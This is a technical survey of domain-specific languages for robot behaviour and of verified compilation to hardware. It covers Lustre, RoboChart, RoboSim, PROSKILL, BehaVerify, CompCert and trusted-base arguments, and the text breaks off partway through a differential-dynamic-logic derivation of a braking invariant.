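# Domain-specific languages for robot behaviour and their verified compilation to hardware

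## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A domain-specific language (DSL) is a programming language for one kind of task. Engineers use a robot DSL to write rules that state what a robot does, or may do, under given conditions. A compiler is a program that translates code into another form, and verified compilation uses a compiler that comes with a mathematical proof that its output behaves as its input does. The proposal is to build safe robots by combining the two. Engineers start from a requirement, for instance that a delivery robot must not drive into people. They write rules in a robot DSL and prove that the rules meet the requirement. A verified compiler turns the rules into a digital circuit, which is made into a chip and installed in the robot. The chip either runs the motors itself or acts as a monitor, a component that watches whatever else runs them and steps in when a rule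 is broken. If every step holds, what the engineers proved about the rules is also true of the robot.

People in robotics, programming languages, hardware design and AI safety have argued for parts of the proposal since about 1990, but it has no founding paper.

### The control loop and a stopping rule

A robot's sensors, such as a counter on a wheel or a laser scanner that measures distances, measure something about the robot or its surroundings. Its actuators, such as motors and brakes, control its movement. A controller connects the two. It repeatedly reads the sensors, computes a command and sends it to the actuators, usually many times a second. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990), a report for the US Air Force, describes circuits that do part of this work. At each tick of a clock, the circuit updates its internal state in constant time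 so that the state keeps matching conditions outside.

The speed of the loop matters because conditions change while it runs. A robot that travels at 95 centimetres per second and measures ten times a second moves 9.5 centimetres between measurements.

A simple rule lets a robot speed up only if it could still stop before the nearest obstacle. Roboticists have used rules of this kind for decades. *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996) describes a controller that considers only the velocities the robot can reach within a short interval and discards those from which it could not stop safely. It scores the rest on progress towards the goal, forward speed and distance to the next obstacle, and picks the velocity with the best score. The robot RHINO used this controller to drive among people at up to 95 centimetres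 per second.

The stopping test is a small part of the system and the part most worth proving correct. A mistake in it can make the robot hit someone, while a badly chosen score makes the robot slow or gets it stuck. Fox and colleagues support the test with extensive experiments, which cover the situations RHINO met, whereas a proof would cover every situation that its assumptions allow.

### From rules to gates

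DSLs are common outside robotics. Gill (2014) gives SQL, for database queries, and spreadsheets, for financial calculation, as examples. A general-purpose language such as Java or C can do everything SQL can, but a DSL can make safety easier to prove by leaving features out. If a robot DSL has no way to write a calculation that runs for ever, nobody has to prove that a given set of rules contains no such calculation.

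Before anyone can prove that a robot's rules are safe, someone has to write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the robot must or must not do. "Do not hit anything" is too vague because it leaves unclear whether a parked robot hits a child who runs into it. A specification has to settle this, perhaps by requiring only that the robot be at rest whenever it touches an obstacle.

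The language also needs a semantics, a mathematical definition of what its programs mean. For a robot DSL, the semantics fixes which commands can follow from which sensor readings. Formal verification then proves that every behaviour the semantics allows meets the specification. The proof is machine-checked, which means it is detailed enough for a program to check each step. The checker can be tiny, and the one for the Metamath system takes 300 lines of Python (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023, *Provably safe systems*). Finding the proof takes far more work. The University of Washington's *Lecture* on verification gives 25 to 30 person-years for verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel, and about 10 for doing it a second time.

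The circuit is at the other end of the chain. Engineers usually describe it in a hardware description language (HDL) such as Verilog, which is on Gill's list of DSLs, rather than drawing it gate by gate. A synthesis tool then turns the description into a netlist, which lists the gates, the memory elements and the wires between them. After several more steps, a factory can make a custom chip from the netlist. Engineers can instead load the circuit into an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose circuit they can configure after manufacture. FPGAs suit projects that need only a few chips.

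With these terms the chain looks like this.

| Link | What must hold for the next link to rely on it |
|---|---|
| Requirement to specification | The mathematical statement excludes the harms that people had in mind |
| Specification to rules | Every run that the rules allow meets the specification, if the assumptions about the world are true |
| Rules to circuit description | The circuit does nothing that the rules do not allow |
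| Circuit description to netlist | The gates and wires behave as the description does |
| Netlist to chip | The physical chip behaves as the netlist does |
| Chip to robot | Sensors, brakes and surroundings are as the assumptions state |

### Why the links add up

Call the full record of one run a trace: what the sensors read, which commands went out, and how the robot and the obstacles moved. Let Tr(P) be the set of traces in which the commands follow the rules P, and Tr(C) the set in which they come from the circuit C. Let A be the set of traces in which the assumptions about the world hold, and S the set of traces that satisfy the safety property. Suppose somebody has proved two things:

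Tr(P) ∩ A ⊆ S (under the assumptions, the rules are safe)

Tr(C) ⊆ Tr(P) (the circuit does nothing that the rules do not allow)

It follows that

Tr(C) ∩ A ⊆ S (under the same assumptions, the circuit is safe)

The conclusion follows because any run of the circuit in which the assumptions hold is also a run of the rules, by the second line, and is therefore safe, by the first. Nearly all the work is in proving these two premises. This work divides well because only the first premise involves the physics of braking, so whoever verifies the compiler can ignore the physics and deal only with readings and commands.

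*Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) makes this argument for software. It describes CompCert, a verified compiler for most of the C language, and shows that if every behaviour of the compiled code is a behaviour of the source program, then the compiled code meets any specification that the source meets. One proof about the compiler therefore replaces a separate proof for every program and every specification. The argument requires that the source program never "go wrong", for example by reading past the end of an array. A robot DSL can help by having no such operations.

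The circuit's behaviours need only be among those the rules allow. Leroy considers requiring the two sets to be equal and rejects this as too strong, because a language may leave choices open and the compiler must be free to make them. For example, the stopping rule permits any speed that leaves room to brake, so a circuit that always takes the slowest of these speeds is a correct translation.

This one-way relation suits safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Any violation of such a property shows up after finitely many steps, as when a robot hits a wall at a particular moment. Removing some of the permitted runs cannot introduce a violation, and neither can breaking off a sequence of commands early. Early stops matter because real compilers often guarantee a little less than full inclusion. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019) explain in *Trace-Relating Compiler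 Correctness and Secure Compilation* that the verified compiler CakeML guarantees a match with the source program only until the compiled program runs out of memory. A ban on certain commands still holds under this weaker guarantee, but a requirement that the robot eventually send the command to dock at its charger does not.

If a controller stops sending commands while the wheels are turning, it has sent no forbidden command, but the robot may still roll into a wall. The specification therefore has to cover the robot's motion as well as its commands, and something has to apply the brakes when the commands stop.

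The argument also doesn't show that the robot does its job, which engineers have to establish by other means. A robot that never moves is safe under the stopping rule. Similarly, Leroy remarks that a compiler that rejects every program counts as verified.

A further complication is that rules and circuits seldom have the same vocabulary. A rule may mention a speed in metres per second where the circuit has a pattern of bits on some wires, and one round of the control loop may take thousands of clock ticks. The plain inclusion Tr(C) ⊆ Tr(P) then makes no sense as written. Abate and colleagues replace it with a relation s ~ t, read as "source trace s corresponds to target trace t", and require that every trace t of the compiled program correspond to some trace s of the source. If the source satisfies a property π, the compiled program is then sure to satisfy

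τ(π) = { t : there is some s in π with s ~ t }

This is the original property expressed in terms of the circuit. The theorem is worthless if the relation is badly chosen. If every source trace corresponds to every target trace, every compiler counts as correct, including one that turns "brake" into "accelerate". Abate and colleagues conclude that an outsider can trust a machine-checked proof without understanding it, but must understand the statement it proves.

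The reasoning extends to translations with many steps. CompCert's verified part has 14 passes and 8 intermediate languages, and Leroy shows that composing two verified passes gives a verified compiler, provided that each intermediate language has a semantics. A pass can also stay unverified if a separate program checks after each run that the output matches the input, a technique called translation validation. If the checker is proved correct, the guarantee is as strong as that of a verified pass, though the checker may reject some correct output.

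### What one bad link does

Suppose the rules are proved safe but their translation to a circuit has not been verified. A translation fault that swaps the two sides of a comparison would make the robot speed up when it has no room to stop, and the proof about the rules would still be valid.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes faults of this kind in its review of known bugs in CompCert and its offshoots. In one, the compiler printed certain arithmetic instructions with their arguments in the wrong order. In another, an offshoot printed "nand" instructions as "and", the opposite logical operation. Both errors were in the unverified code that writes out the finished program as text. None of the problems that Monniaux and Boulmé found were in the verified parts, which is good evidence that compiler proofs work and that errors collect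 in the code the proofs don't cover.

Two correctness proofs also cannot be combined if they assume different meanings for the language they share. Pike (2012) describes Copilot, a DSL for monitors, and notes that its compiler produces C code, which CompCert takes as input. Joining the two would require both to give C the same meaning. In the post *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala gives an example of a mismatch, in which a program reads the 101st element of a list of 100. The program's proof assumes that such a read returns a harmless default value, while the compiler's proof assumes that it voids all guarantees. The compiler is therefore free to delete safety checks later in the program, and the compiled program is unsafe even though both proofs are valid.

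### The trusted base

A proof's trusted base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be right for its conclusion to hold in reality. The University of Washington notes list its contents as the specification, the tools and the environment. The robot's specification is the mathematical version of "do not hit people", and no proof can show that it matches what its writers meant.

The tools include the proof checker. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant behind CompCert, but think it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally use such a bug to "prove" a false theorem about a compiler. They worry more about dull components such as printers, assemblers and linkers, and warn that a trusted base may be larger than people naively expect.

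The environment includes the chip, the sensors, the brakes and the floor. If the floor is wet and the robot brakes at half the assumed rate, the run lies outside A and the theorem doesn't cover it. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* sensibly suggests proving the code safe on the condition that the sensors work, then measuring how reliably they do. As long as the rest of the trusted base is sound, harm can occur only when an assumption fails, so the probability of harm is at most the probability of such a failure. The accuracy of this bound depends on the measurements.

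Chlipala argues that the trusted base can shrink as layers are added. If engineers verify the program, the compiler and the processor in a single proof, the definitions of the languages in between become steps inside that proof, and only the specifications at the top and bottom still need to be trusted. A mistake in one of the intermediate definitions either makes the proof fail or does not matter for the final theorem.

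### Who argues for which link

Rosenschein and Kaelbling described much of the proposal's overall structure in 1990. They wanted a programmer to describe the world and the robot's intended behaviour, and a compiler to turn that description into efficient code for a real robot. Their languages Rex and Gapps were part of this effort, but a verified compiler was not among their stated objectives. Chlipala gives the closest modern statement of the idea, although he starts from ordinary software rather than a robot DSL. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to a lightbulb controller.

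The compiler part of the proposal rests on work by Leroy and by Kanabar (2024), who argues that a verified compiler lets users reason about source code and apply the result directly to the machine code that runs. The hardware part rests on *Provably Safe AI* (2024), in which Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro call for components with provable security properties and for small demonstrations that extend from hardware to software.

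The case for the language comes from robotics. *PROSKILL* (2024) presents a language for robot skills that translates automatically into a formal model. Engineers can check the model's properties before the robot executes that same model. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a DSL for behaviour trees, a graphical way of sequencing a robot's actions. The engineer writes the specification alongside the behaviour, and a tool checks the behaviour against it. BehaVerify can also generate a working program from the same source and has run on several robots. It generates Python and Haskell, so most of the work of compiling to a circuit remains.

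## Languages for describing what a robot does

Most robot software is written in C++ or Python, and a proof about such a program has to account for everything the language allows. A Python function can change a variable that a distant part of the program depends on, allocate memory at any time, or loop forever. A robot DSL leaves out the features that make these proofs difficult, but each omission limits what programmers can express.

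### What the restrictions buy and cost

A program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so a tool called a model checker can in principle visit every state the program can reach and look for violations of its specification. Such a program cannot store a list that grows without a preset limit, such as a map of a building of unknown size. Even a finite number of states can be far too many to check. Ten eight-bit variables, for example, allow about 10²⁴ combinations of values. This problem, called "state explosion", forces people to keep the models they check small.

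A DSL can also limit how long each step takes. If the language has no recursion or open-ended loops, every pass through the control loop ends, so the robot always gets its next command. A search for a route through a warehouse has no convenient limit on its length, so the programmer has to leave it to other software or spread it over many passes. The language guarantees only that some limit exists, and engineers still have to work out whether each pass fits into the time available on their processor, such as a tenth of a second.

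Many DSLs make the programmer declare every way a program can affect the rest of the robot. If a rule about the headlights has no declared access to the brakes, a proof about braking can ignore that rule. But the programmer can't call a library until someone has declared what it can affect.

A defined semantics forces people to make decisions they otherwise leave to chance. Suppose a robot is turning away from one obstacle when its sensor reports another. The robot could remember the report and act on it after the turn, or drop it. *Verified Simulation for Robotics* (Cavalcanti, Sampaio and colleagues, 2019) points out that the right choice depends on how long the turn takes, since after a slow turn the obstacle may no longer be in the way. A C++ programmer can make this choice without noticing, by writing a line that clears the sensor's reading.

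### The stopping rule in Lustre

Lustre, which dates from 1987, is a synchronous language: programs run in ticks, and the programmer treats the computation in each tick as taking no time. Every variable is a stream, a sequence with one value per tick, and a program is a set of equations that hold at every tick. The expression `pre x` means the value of `x` at the previous tick, and `a -> b` means `a` at the first tick and `b` afterwards. The stopping rule fits in a few lines:

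```
node stopping_rule (v, d : real) returns (brake : bool);
var top, need : real;
let
  top   = v + A*T;
  need  = (v + top)/2.0 * T + top*top/(2.0*B);
  brake = need > d or (false -> (pre brake and v > 0.0));
tel
```

The inputs are the robot's speed `v` and the distance `d` to the nearest obstacle, which is stationary. The constants are the tick length `T`, the maximum acceleration `A` and the braking rate `B`. In the worst case, the robot accelerates for the whole next tick, reaches the speed `top` and then brakes to a stop. `need` is the distance it travels in that time. If the obstacle is closer than `need`, the robot brakes now. The last part of the third equation keeps the brakes on until the robot stops, even if the scanner briefly loses sight of the obstacle.

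With a tick of 0.1 seconds and 0.5 metres per second squared for both `A` and `B`, a robot moving at 0.95 metres per second could reach 1 metre per second by the end of the tick. It would cover 9.75 centimetres during the tick and another metre while braking, so under the rule it brakes at any distance below about 1.10 metres.

The program keeps one bit between ticks, contains no loops and affects only `brake`. Lustre compilers also reject equations in which a value depends on itself within the same tick. The idea of programming robots this way is old, and *PROSKILL* classifies Rex and Gapps, the languages of Rosenschein and Kaelbling's group, as synchronous approaches.

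### State machines in RoboChart

Equations suit rules that apply at all times, but they are awkward for describing a sequence of tasks, such as driving to a shelf, picking up a box and returning. A state machine describes such a sequence more naturally, by listing the robot's possible activities as states and the conditions for moving from one to another.

RoboChart is a graphical DSL for state machines and belongs to RoboStar, a family of robot notations from the University of York and its partners. A RoboChart module contains one robotic platform and one or more controllers. The platform lists what the hardware offers: events such as a sensor report, operations such as "move at this speed", and variables that hardware and software share. Each controller contains one or more state machines, which make the decisions. The state machines use only what the platform lists, so the same model can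 be used for any robot that offers those events, operations and variables.

Cavalcanti and colleagues use a small robot that drives, stops at obstacles and turns away. Written out as text, its state machine looks roughly like this:

```
Moving    on entry:          move(lv, 0), then wait 1
          on obstacle:       reset clock, stop(), wait 0 or 1, go to Turning
Turning   on entry:          move(0, av)
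          clock >= PI/av:    go to Moving
```

Here `lv` is the forward speed and `av` is the turning speed. Operations take no time unless the model includes a wait, so the first wait gives the hardware one time unit to respond. "Wait 0 or 1" allows the robot to stop at once or after a moment.

Unlike the Lustre program, this machine contains no distances. It calls `stop()` when the platform reports an obstacle, and whether the robot stops in time depends on the sensor and the brakes.

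The meaning of a RoboChart model is a process in tock-CSP, a version of CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes) in which the event `tock` marks the passage of one unit of time. CSP is a process algebra, a mathematical notation for describing which events can happen in which order. The central relation is refinement, written P ⊑ Q, where P is the specification and Q is the system. In its simplest form, refinement means that P allows every sequence of events that Q can perform, written Tr(Q) ⊆ Tr(P). The model checker FDR tests whether refinement holds and, if not, produces a sequence of events that leads to the violation.

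Li, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Formal design, verification and implementation of robotic controller software via RoboChart*, applied all this to a robot that explores an arena and heads for a charging station when its battery runs low. They set four requirements. The robot must stop on command. At the charging station it must flash its lights, stop and still accept a command. When it meets an obstacle it must turn away or reverse, and it must immediately read its odometer, which measures the distance travelled. In CSP, the first requirement is

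R1 = CHAOS(Σ) Θ{cmd} (StopOp ; STOP)

CHAOS(Σ) allows any events in any order. When the event `cmd` occurs, the part in brackets takes over and allows only a call to the stop operation, followed by nothing but the passage of time. FDR confirmed that the model refines R1. It used a form of refinement in which the model must also accept events the specification requires, so a model that refused to call the stop operation would fail.

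R1 is weaker than "the robot stops on command". Li and colleagues note that the time limit applies to the software's call, not the robot's motion, so R1 holds even if the wheels keep turning for a while.

In an earlier version of the model, FDR found a run in which the robot changed direction before reading the odometer. The robot compares two odometer readings to judge whether it is stuck, and this fault let it use an old or unset value. A test could easily miss such a fault. After the repair, FDR checked each requirement in a couple of seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

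Li and colleagues then generated C++ from the model and ran it in simulation and on two small robots: the e-puck, which is about 7 centimetres across, and the hexaberry, which carries a Raspberry Pi computer. The infrared beacon disturbed the proximity sensors, so the robots dodged obstacles that weren't there until the team filtered the readings. The team also had to set the turning time separately for each robot. Neither problem violates the four requirements, which concern only what the software does with the events it receives.

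Nobody has proved the code generator correct. Li and colleagues recorded the states and events of actual runs and used FDR to check that the model allows them. This is weaker than translation validation, which would cover every run of the generated program. The generator handles only one controller with one state machine, and programmers write by hand the code that connects the generated program to the sensors and motors.

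### From events to cycles in RoboSim

A RoboChart machine reacts whenever an event happens, whereas a real controller reads its sensors at fixed intervals. RoboSim is the cyclic version of RoboChart. In each cycle, a RoboSim program reads the sensor registers, computes, writes to the actuator registers and waits for the next cycle. The marker `exec` shows where the machine must wait. Events become true-or-false variables, so the programmer can also state what happens when an event, such as an obstacle appearing, has not occurred.

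A direct comparison of the two models fails, because one contains events at arbitrary times and the other contains reads and writes at fixed times. Cavalcanti and colleagues bridge the gap with a set of assumptions K. These match each event with a register and state that no event occurs between readings and that the program calls each operation at most once per cycle. If D is the RoboChart design and R the RoboSim model, FDR checks

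(D ∥ K) ⊑ R

where ∥ means that D and K run side by side and must agree on the events they share. The check hides the RoboChart events, so that only reads and writes count.

A quicker check comes first. If D ∥ K can get stuck, the design does not fit the chosen cycle length. In the example above, `PI` is 45 and `av` is 15, so a turn takes 3 time units. Cycles of 1 or 3 units work, but a cycle of 2 fails because the command to drive on falls in the middle of a cycle, when the program cannot act.

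Cavalcanti and colleagues also planted mistakes in the RoboSim model to see whether the refinement check would catch them. It caught two swapped conditions and a missing `exec` that let the program call `move` twice in one cycle. It also caught an extra transition that allowed the robot to ignore an obstacle, which would defeat the stopping rule.

FDR cannot check whether K is true of a real robot. Cavalcanti and colleagues say engineers need a separate, informal argument that the sensor detects any obstacle within the distance the robot travels in one cycle.

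### Stating assumptions about the surroundings in RoboWorld

Engineers often leave their assumptions about a robot and its environment unwritten. In *RoboWorld*, Baxter, Carvalho and colleagues present a language for recording these assumptions in restricted English that a program can translate into mathematics. For example, "The arena has obstacles" is a complete RoboWorld statement. One part of a RoboWorld document describes the arena, the robot and the objects around it. Another part uses these descriptions to define the events and operations of the RoboChart platform. It can specify, for example, how close an obstacle must be before the event `obstacle` occurs.

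RoboWorld's semantics combines events with continuously changing quantities, such as the robot's position, and can use differential equations to describe how those quantities change. The resulting process runs alongside the RoboChart process, and the two share the event `tock` to keep their clocks synchronised. A RoboWorld document covers every environment that fits its statements, unlike a simulation, which shows only one. The document is a way to write down the set A from the earlier argument about traces.

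By default, the robot may start anywhere in the arena, including right in front of a wall. This is cautious because if the proof fails for such a start, the author will see that an assumption is missing and can add it. The default of no wind or rain is less cautious. An author who forgets to specify wind gets a proof for a windless world, with no warning about the omission.

### A drone monitor on a safety board

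In *Engineering safe robotics software from simulation models via RoboSim*, Ribeiro, Almeida and colleagues take a RoboSim model closer to hardware. Their example is a monitor for a firefighting drone, a DJI Matrice 600 Pro with a water bag and pump. The monitor receives a start signal, a battery signal and a stream of bits from the ground station, and its one output indicates whether the mission may continue. If the battery runs low or the bits fail to match the expected pattern for too long, the output becomes false and the drone must return to base.

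FDR confirmed that the model behaves correctly in both cases, never gets stuck and is deterministic. FDR needs a value for every constant, so the result applies only to a pattern of two bits and a particular time limit. The checks also assume that every input arrives in every cycle.

The target is the CLEARSY Safety Platform, a board with two PIC32 microcontrollers that is certified under railway safety standards. Two separate toolchains compile the monitor, and each microcontroller runs both compiled versions. If the results or the memories differ, the board switches off its outputs and keeps them off until someone resets it. Ribeiro and colleagues chose "no power" to mean "return to base", so a board that loses power triggers the safe action. The stopping rule needs the same arrangement, with brakes that engage when the signal disappears.

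Programs for the board are written in B0, a restricted form of the specification language B. A condition may contain only one comparison, and an assignment may combine at most two values. Because of these limits, translating one state of the drone monitor took 19 variables for partial conditions and another 10 for the conditions built from them. Numbers are unsigned integers, so the Lustre stopping rule would have to work in whole millimetres and round the required distance up.

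People currently translate RoboSim to B0 by hand, following written guidelines, but a tool is in development. To validate a translation, Ribeiro and colleagues take runs that the RoboSim model forbids and use another model checker to confirm that the B program cannot perform them. They do not report flying the drone with the board on it.

### Skills and behaviour trees

Skill languages work at a higher level than RoboChart. A skill is an action such as "take off" or "go to this point", with conditions for starting it and for letting it continue. In the notation of *PROSKILL*, a crude stopping rule could look like this:

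```
(defskill drive
  :precondition (start_clear (path Clear))
  :invariant    (still_clear (:guard (path Clear)))
  :action       (drive_forward))
```

The robot starts driving only if `path` has the value `Clear`, and an engine interrupts the action as soon as the value changes. State variables in *PROSKILL* hold either a whole number in a fixed range or one of a few named values, so another program has to compare the distances and set `path`.

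*PROSKILL* produces a formal model in FIACRE, a language for systems with timing. During verification, the model checker tries every outcome that an action can have within its stated time. On the robot, C or C++ code carries out the action and reports what happened. Every trace of the running version is also a trace of the version the model checker explored, so safety results carry over as long as the code behaves as the skill describes, for example by finishing within the stated time.

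RobotLanguage has similar skills and adds resources, which represent things the skills use, such as the motors or the battery. Its tools generate C++ code for ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software libraries, and this code checks the conditions while the robot runs. Programmers again write the actions themselves.

Raïs, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems*, show what gets lost when the actions stay outside the model. Their robot has a skill for driving and none for recharging, so it obviously can't keep driving for ever. The model checker nevertheless failed to prove this, because nothing in the skill model drains the battery. Raïs and colleagues found two remedies. They could add a model of the action in which each metre uses two units of charge, or they could keep the simple model and prove

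FG Critical ⇒ FG ¬Running

where FG means "from some moment on, always". If the battery eventually stays critical, the driving eventually ends. This version needs a much smaller model, but someone has to justify the assumption about the battery. Neither remedy establishes that the real driving code matches its model, which Raïs and colleagues leave to future work.

Behaviour trees, which came from video games, arrange actions in a tree that the robot runs through from the root at each tick. A sequence node runs its children in order until one fails, a fallback node tries them until one succeeds, and a parallel node runs several at once. The stopping rule could be a fallback node whose first child is a sequence of "is the path clear?" and "drive", and whose second child is "brake".

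This tree's safety depends on the type of sequence node it uses, which the drawing doesn't show. Some sequence nodes check every condition again at each tick. Others skip children that have already succeeded, so the robot checks the path once and then drives into any obstacle that appears later. A tool such as BehaVerify therefore needs an exact definition of each node before it can prove anything. *PROSKILL* also criticises behaviour trees for having no explicit notion of time.

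Ease of use also matters, because a language protects people only if roboticists use it. *PROSKILL* suggests that roboticists find RoboChart too complex or cumbersome, but offers no data, and Li and colleagues list user studies as future work.

All these languages assume that the robot's components fit together. If a scanner reports distances in millimetres but the stopping rule uses metres, the robot treats a wall half a metre away as half a kilometre away. ROSpec (2025) is a DSL for the separate problem of misconfigured components.

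### When a language model writes the program

A small language is also easier for an AI system to write correctly. Chen, Nie and colleagues (2025) describe NRTrans in *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees*. A user states a task in plain words, and a large language model turns it into a program in a DSL called RSL. A compiler then checks the program. If it finds errors, a debugger turns them into short messages, and the model tries again.

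RSL has twelve commands, including `FORWARD`, `TURNLEFT`, `GOTO` and `GRASP`. Each takes at most two arguments, and numbers must be positive so that `FORWARD` can't move the robot backward. NRTrans had a success rate 53.6% higher on average than an earlier method in which the model writes Python-like code. The feedback loop raised the success rate by 91.6%, and a model with only 2 billion parameters reached 92%.

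The "correctness guarantees" in the title are much weaker than a proof of safety. The compiler checks only grammar, so it accepts an order to drive 50 metres forward when a wall is 1 metre away. RSL has no conditions or loops, so a program cannot include a rule to stop before an obstacle. A robot that runs such programs needs a separate monitor that enforces this rule whatever the program commands. Chen and colleagues do show that a compiler's error messages help a language model repair its own programs. In a language with a full semantics, counterexamples from FDR could also help the model repair errors in behaviour.

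### No common semantics and no path to a circuit

The robot languages differ both in what gives their programs meaning and in what their tools produce.

| Language | What defines the meaning | What the program becomes |
|---|---|---|
| RoboChart | tock-CSP | C++ |
| RoboSim | tock-CSP | B0 by hand, then code for two microcontrollers |
| PROSKILL | FIACRE | A model that a software engine executes, with C or C++ for the actions |
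| RobotLanguage | Transition systems | C++ for ROS 2 |
| RSL | A grammar, with no semantics for proofs | Python |

An engineer who proves a property of a skill in *PROSKILL* cannot use the result in a RoboSim model until someone relates the traces of the two languages. RoboChart, RoboSim and RoboWorld have been related in this way, but their designers planned for it and gave the languages compatible mathematical foundations.

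None of the tools in the table produces a circuit. RoboSim and Lustre programs are closest in form to one, because a digital circuit also reads its inputs, computes and stores results in step with a clock. In the Lustre stopping rule, `pre brake` would become a one-bit memory element. The real numbers `v`, `d` and `need` are harder to translate, because a compiler has to represent each with a fixed number of bits. Someone then has to prove that the rounding never makes the robot brake too late.

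## Proving that the rules keep the robot safe

The argument about traces needs a proof of its first premise, Tr(P) ∩ A ⊆ S, which means that under the assumptions A, every run the rules allow is safe. Engineers can prove this in four main ways. A model checker explores every state of a finite model. A theorem prover proves properties of continuous motion. A type checker proves conditions on a program's variables during compilation. A synthesis tool starts from the specification and builds a controller that meets it.

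### Checking every state with BehaVerify

BehaVerify translates behaviour trees into models for nuXmv, a model checker. Serbinowska and colleagues illustrate it with a drone on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. At each tick, the tree checks whether the drone has reached its goal and, if so, requests a new one. Otherwise the drone moves one square north, south, east or west. The tree doesn't specify the direction, so nuXmv has to check all four. Between ticks, a model of the environment moves the drone and places any new goal on an arbitrary square.

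The engineer writes the specification in a temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs with operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually"). Computation tree logic (CTL) also describes the choices open at each state, with A for "on every path from here" and E for "on at least one path". One letter can make a large difference:

AG AF (the drone is at its goal)

AG EF (the drone is at its goal)

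The version with AF means that the drone always reaches its goal eventually, whatever directions it picks. This is false, and nuXmv can produce a counterexample in which the drone moves north and south forever. The version with EF means only that the drone can always still reach its goal, which is true.

Many safety properties are simpler than either of these. They are invariants, conditions that hold in every state the system can reach, such as "the drone is never on a square with an obstacle". To check an invariant, a model checker starts with the set of initial states, adds every state one step away, and repeats this until the set stops growing. If no state in the set breaks the condition, the invariant holds. Listing the states one by one would take too much memory, so nuXmv stores whole sets as binary decision diagrams, graphs that stay small when a set has a regular structure.

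BehaVerify computes the result of a whole tick of the behaviour tree and treats it as one step, which Serbinowska and colleagues call "fastforwarding". The more obvious encoding, which makes every visit to a node a separate step, takes 15 steps for two ticks of the drone's tree. A variable may change several times within a tick, so BehaVerify numbers each version, called a stage, and a specification can refer to any stage. When an update is a fixed calculation, such as adding 1 to x, the later stage needs no storage because the tool can write x + 1 wherever that stage occurs.

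Serbinowska and colleagues argue that fastforwarding can skip the intermediate steps without missing a violation, because the semantics of their language already defines a tick as one step. The two encodings also produced the same result in every test that the slower one finished.

They measured the gain on a family of artificial trees, using a six-core computer and a limit of five minutes per check.

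| Nodes in the tree | CTL check, one step per node visit | CTL check, fastforwarding | LTL check, fastforwarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 4.62 s | 0.06 s | 1.31 s |
| 263 | 53.03 s | 0.11 s | 4.27 s |
| 519 | over 5 minutes | 0.24 s | 13.62 s |
| 2,055 | over 5 minutes | 2.24 s | 153.65 s |

The obvious encoding must record which node is active and what each leaf last returned. With 263 nodes, it has about 2²²⁶ possible states, compared with 2¹⁰ for fastforwarding, which stores little more than the program's variables.

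State explosion can therefore still come from the variables. A more realistic drone, which flies in three dimensions and monitors its battery, has about 7.5 million reachable states, and checking that it stays within its height limits took 87 seconds. Serbinowska and colleagues then rewrote the tree to keep its memory in ordinary variables instead of special nodes. This cut the reachable states to about 95,000 and the checking time to half a second.

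They also found a fault in the original tree. The drone is supposed to land when its battery becomes critical, but after a low-battery warning the tree can resume an unfinished action without checking the battery again, so the drone stays in the air. The tree came from users of another tool, whose specification did not mention this requirement, and a model checker can only find violations of properties that have been specified.

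BehaVerify can also check trees in which a neural network makes some of the decisions. It runs the network on every possible input and stores the outputs in a table. On a 10 by 10 grid with 22 obstacles, the table needed 10,000 rows. Neither of the two networks checked ever steered the drone into an obstacle, but one of them, which was 99.95% accurate on its training data, sometimes stopped short of the goal and never reached it. The size of the table depends on the number of possible inputs, not on the size of the network. A network that reads a speed and a distance of 16 bits each would need more than four billion rows.

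These models are a poor fit for the stopping rule because they leave out momentum. The drone on the grid moves one square per tick and can stop instantly. An engineer could add a speed and measure distances in whole centimetres, but would have to round every movement in the cautious direction. The result would also hold for only one set of constants, so a check for a robot that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared would not cover one that brakes at 0.4.

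### Deriving the stopping rule

A moving robot is a hybrid system because its position and speed change continuously, while its controller makes decisions at separate moments. Differential dynamic logic (dL), developed by André Platzer, can describe both in one program. Suppose a robot drives straight towards a stationary obstacle. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, b the braking rate, A the maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between two decisions.

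```
{ { a := -b }
  ∪ { ?(v = 0);     a := 0 }
  ∪ { ?(d > safe);  a := *;  ?(-b <= a <= A) } ;
  t := 0 ;
  { d' = -v, v' = a, t' = 1  &  v >= 0 and t <= ε }
}*
```

`∪` marks a free choice between options. A question mark introduces a test, and an option is unavailable if its test fails. The controller may always brake, may stand still if it has already stopped, and may choose any acceleration up to A if the distance exceeds `safe`, an expression that still has to be found. The differential equations let the robot move for any time up to ε, and the star at the end repeats the whole cycle any number of times.

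Because the choices are free, a proof about this program covers every controller that keeps to the three options, however recklessly it uses them. The theorem to prove is

d ≥ v²/(2b) ∧ v ≥ 0 → [program] (v > 0 → d > 0)

for positive b and ε and any A that is not negative. The square brackets mean "after every run of". In words, a robot that starts with enough room to brake is at rest whenever it touches the obstacle.

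The condition "d > 0 while moving" can't serve as the invariant, because a robot one millimetre from a wall at full speed satisfies it and then crashes. The invariant has to include the room needed for braking. At a braking rate of b, the robot stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). The invariant is therefore

d ≥ v²/(2b)

The invariant holds at the start by assumption, and it implies the safety property because v²/(2b) is positive whenever v is. The remaining step is to show that each of the three options preserves the invariant.

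If the robot stands still, neither side of the inequality changes. If it brakes, d shrinks at the rate v, and the braking distance v²/(2b) shrinks at the rate v·b/b, which is also v, so the inequality stays true until the robot stops.

Acceleration is the hard case. At worst the robot accelerates at A for the full time ε. It covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε, from which it must still be able to brake. This requires

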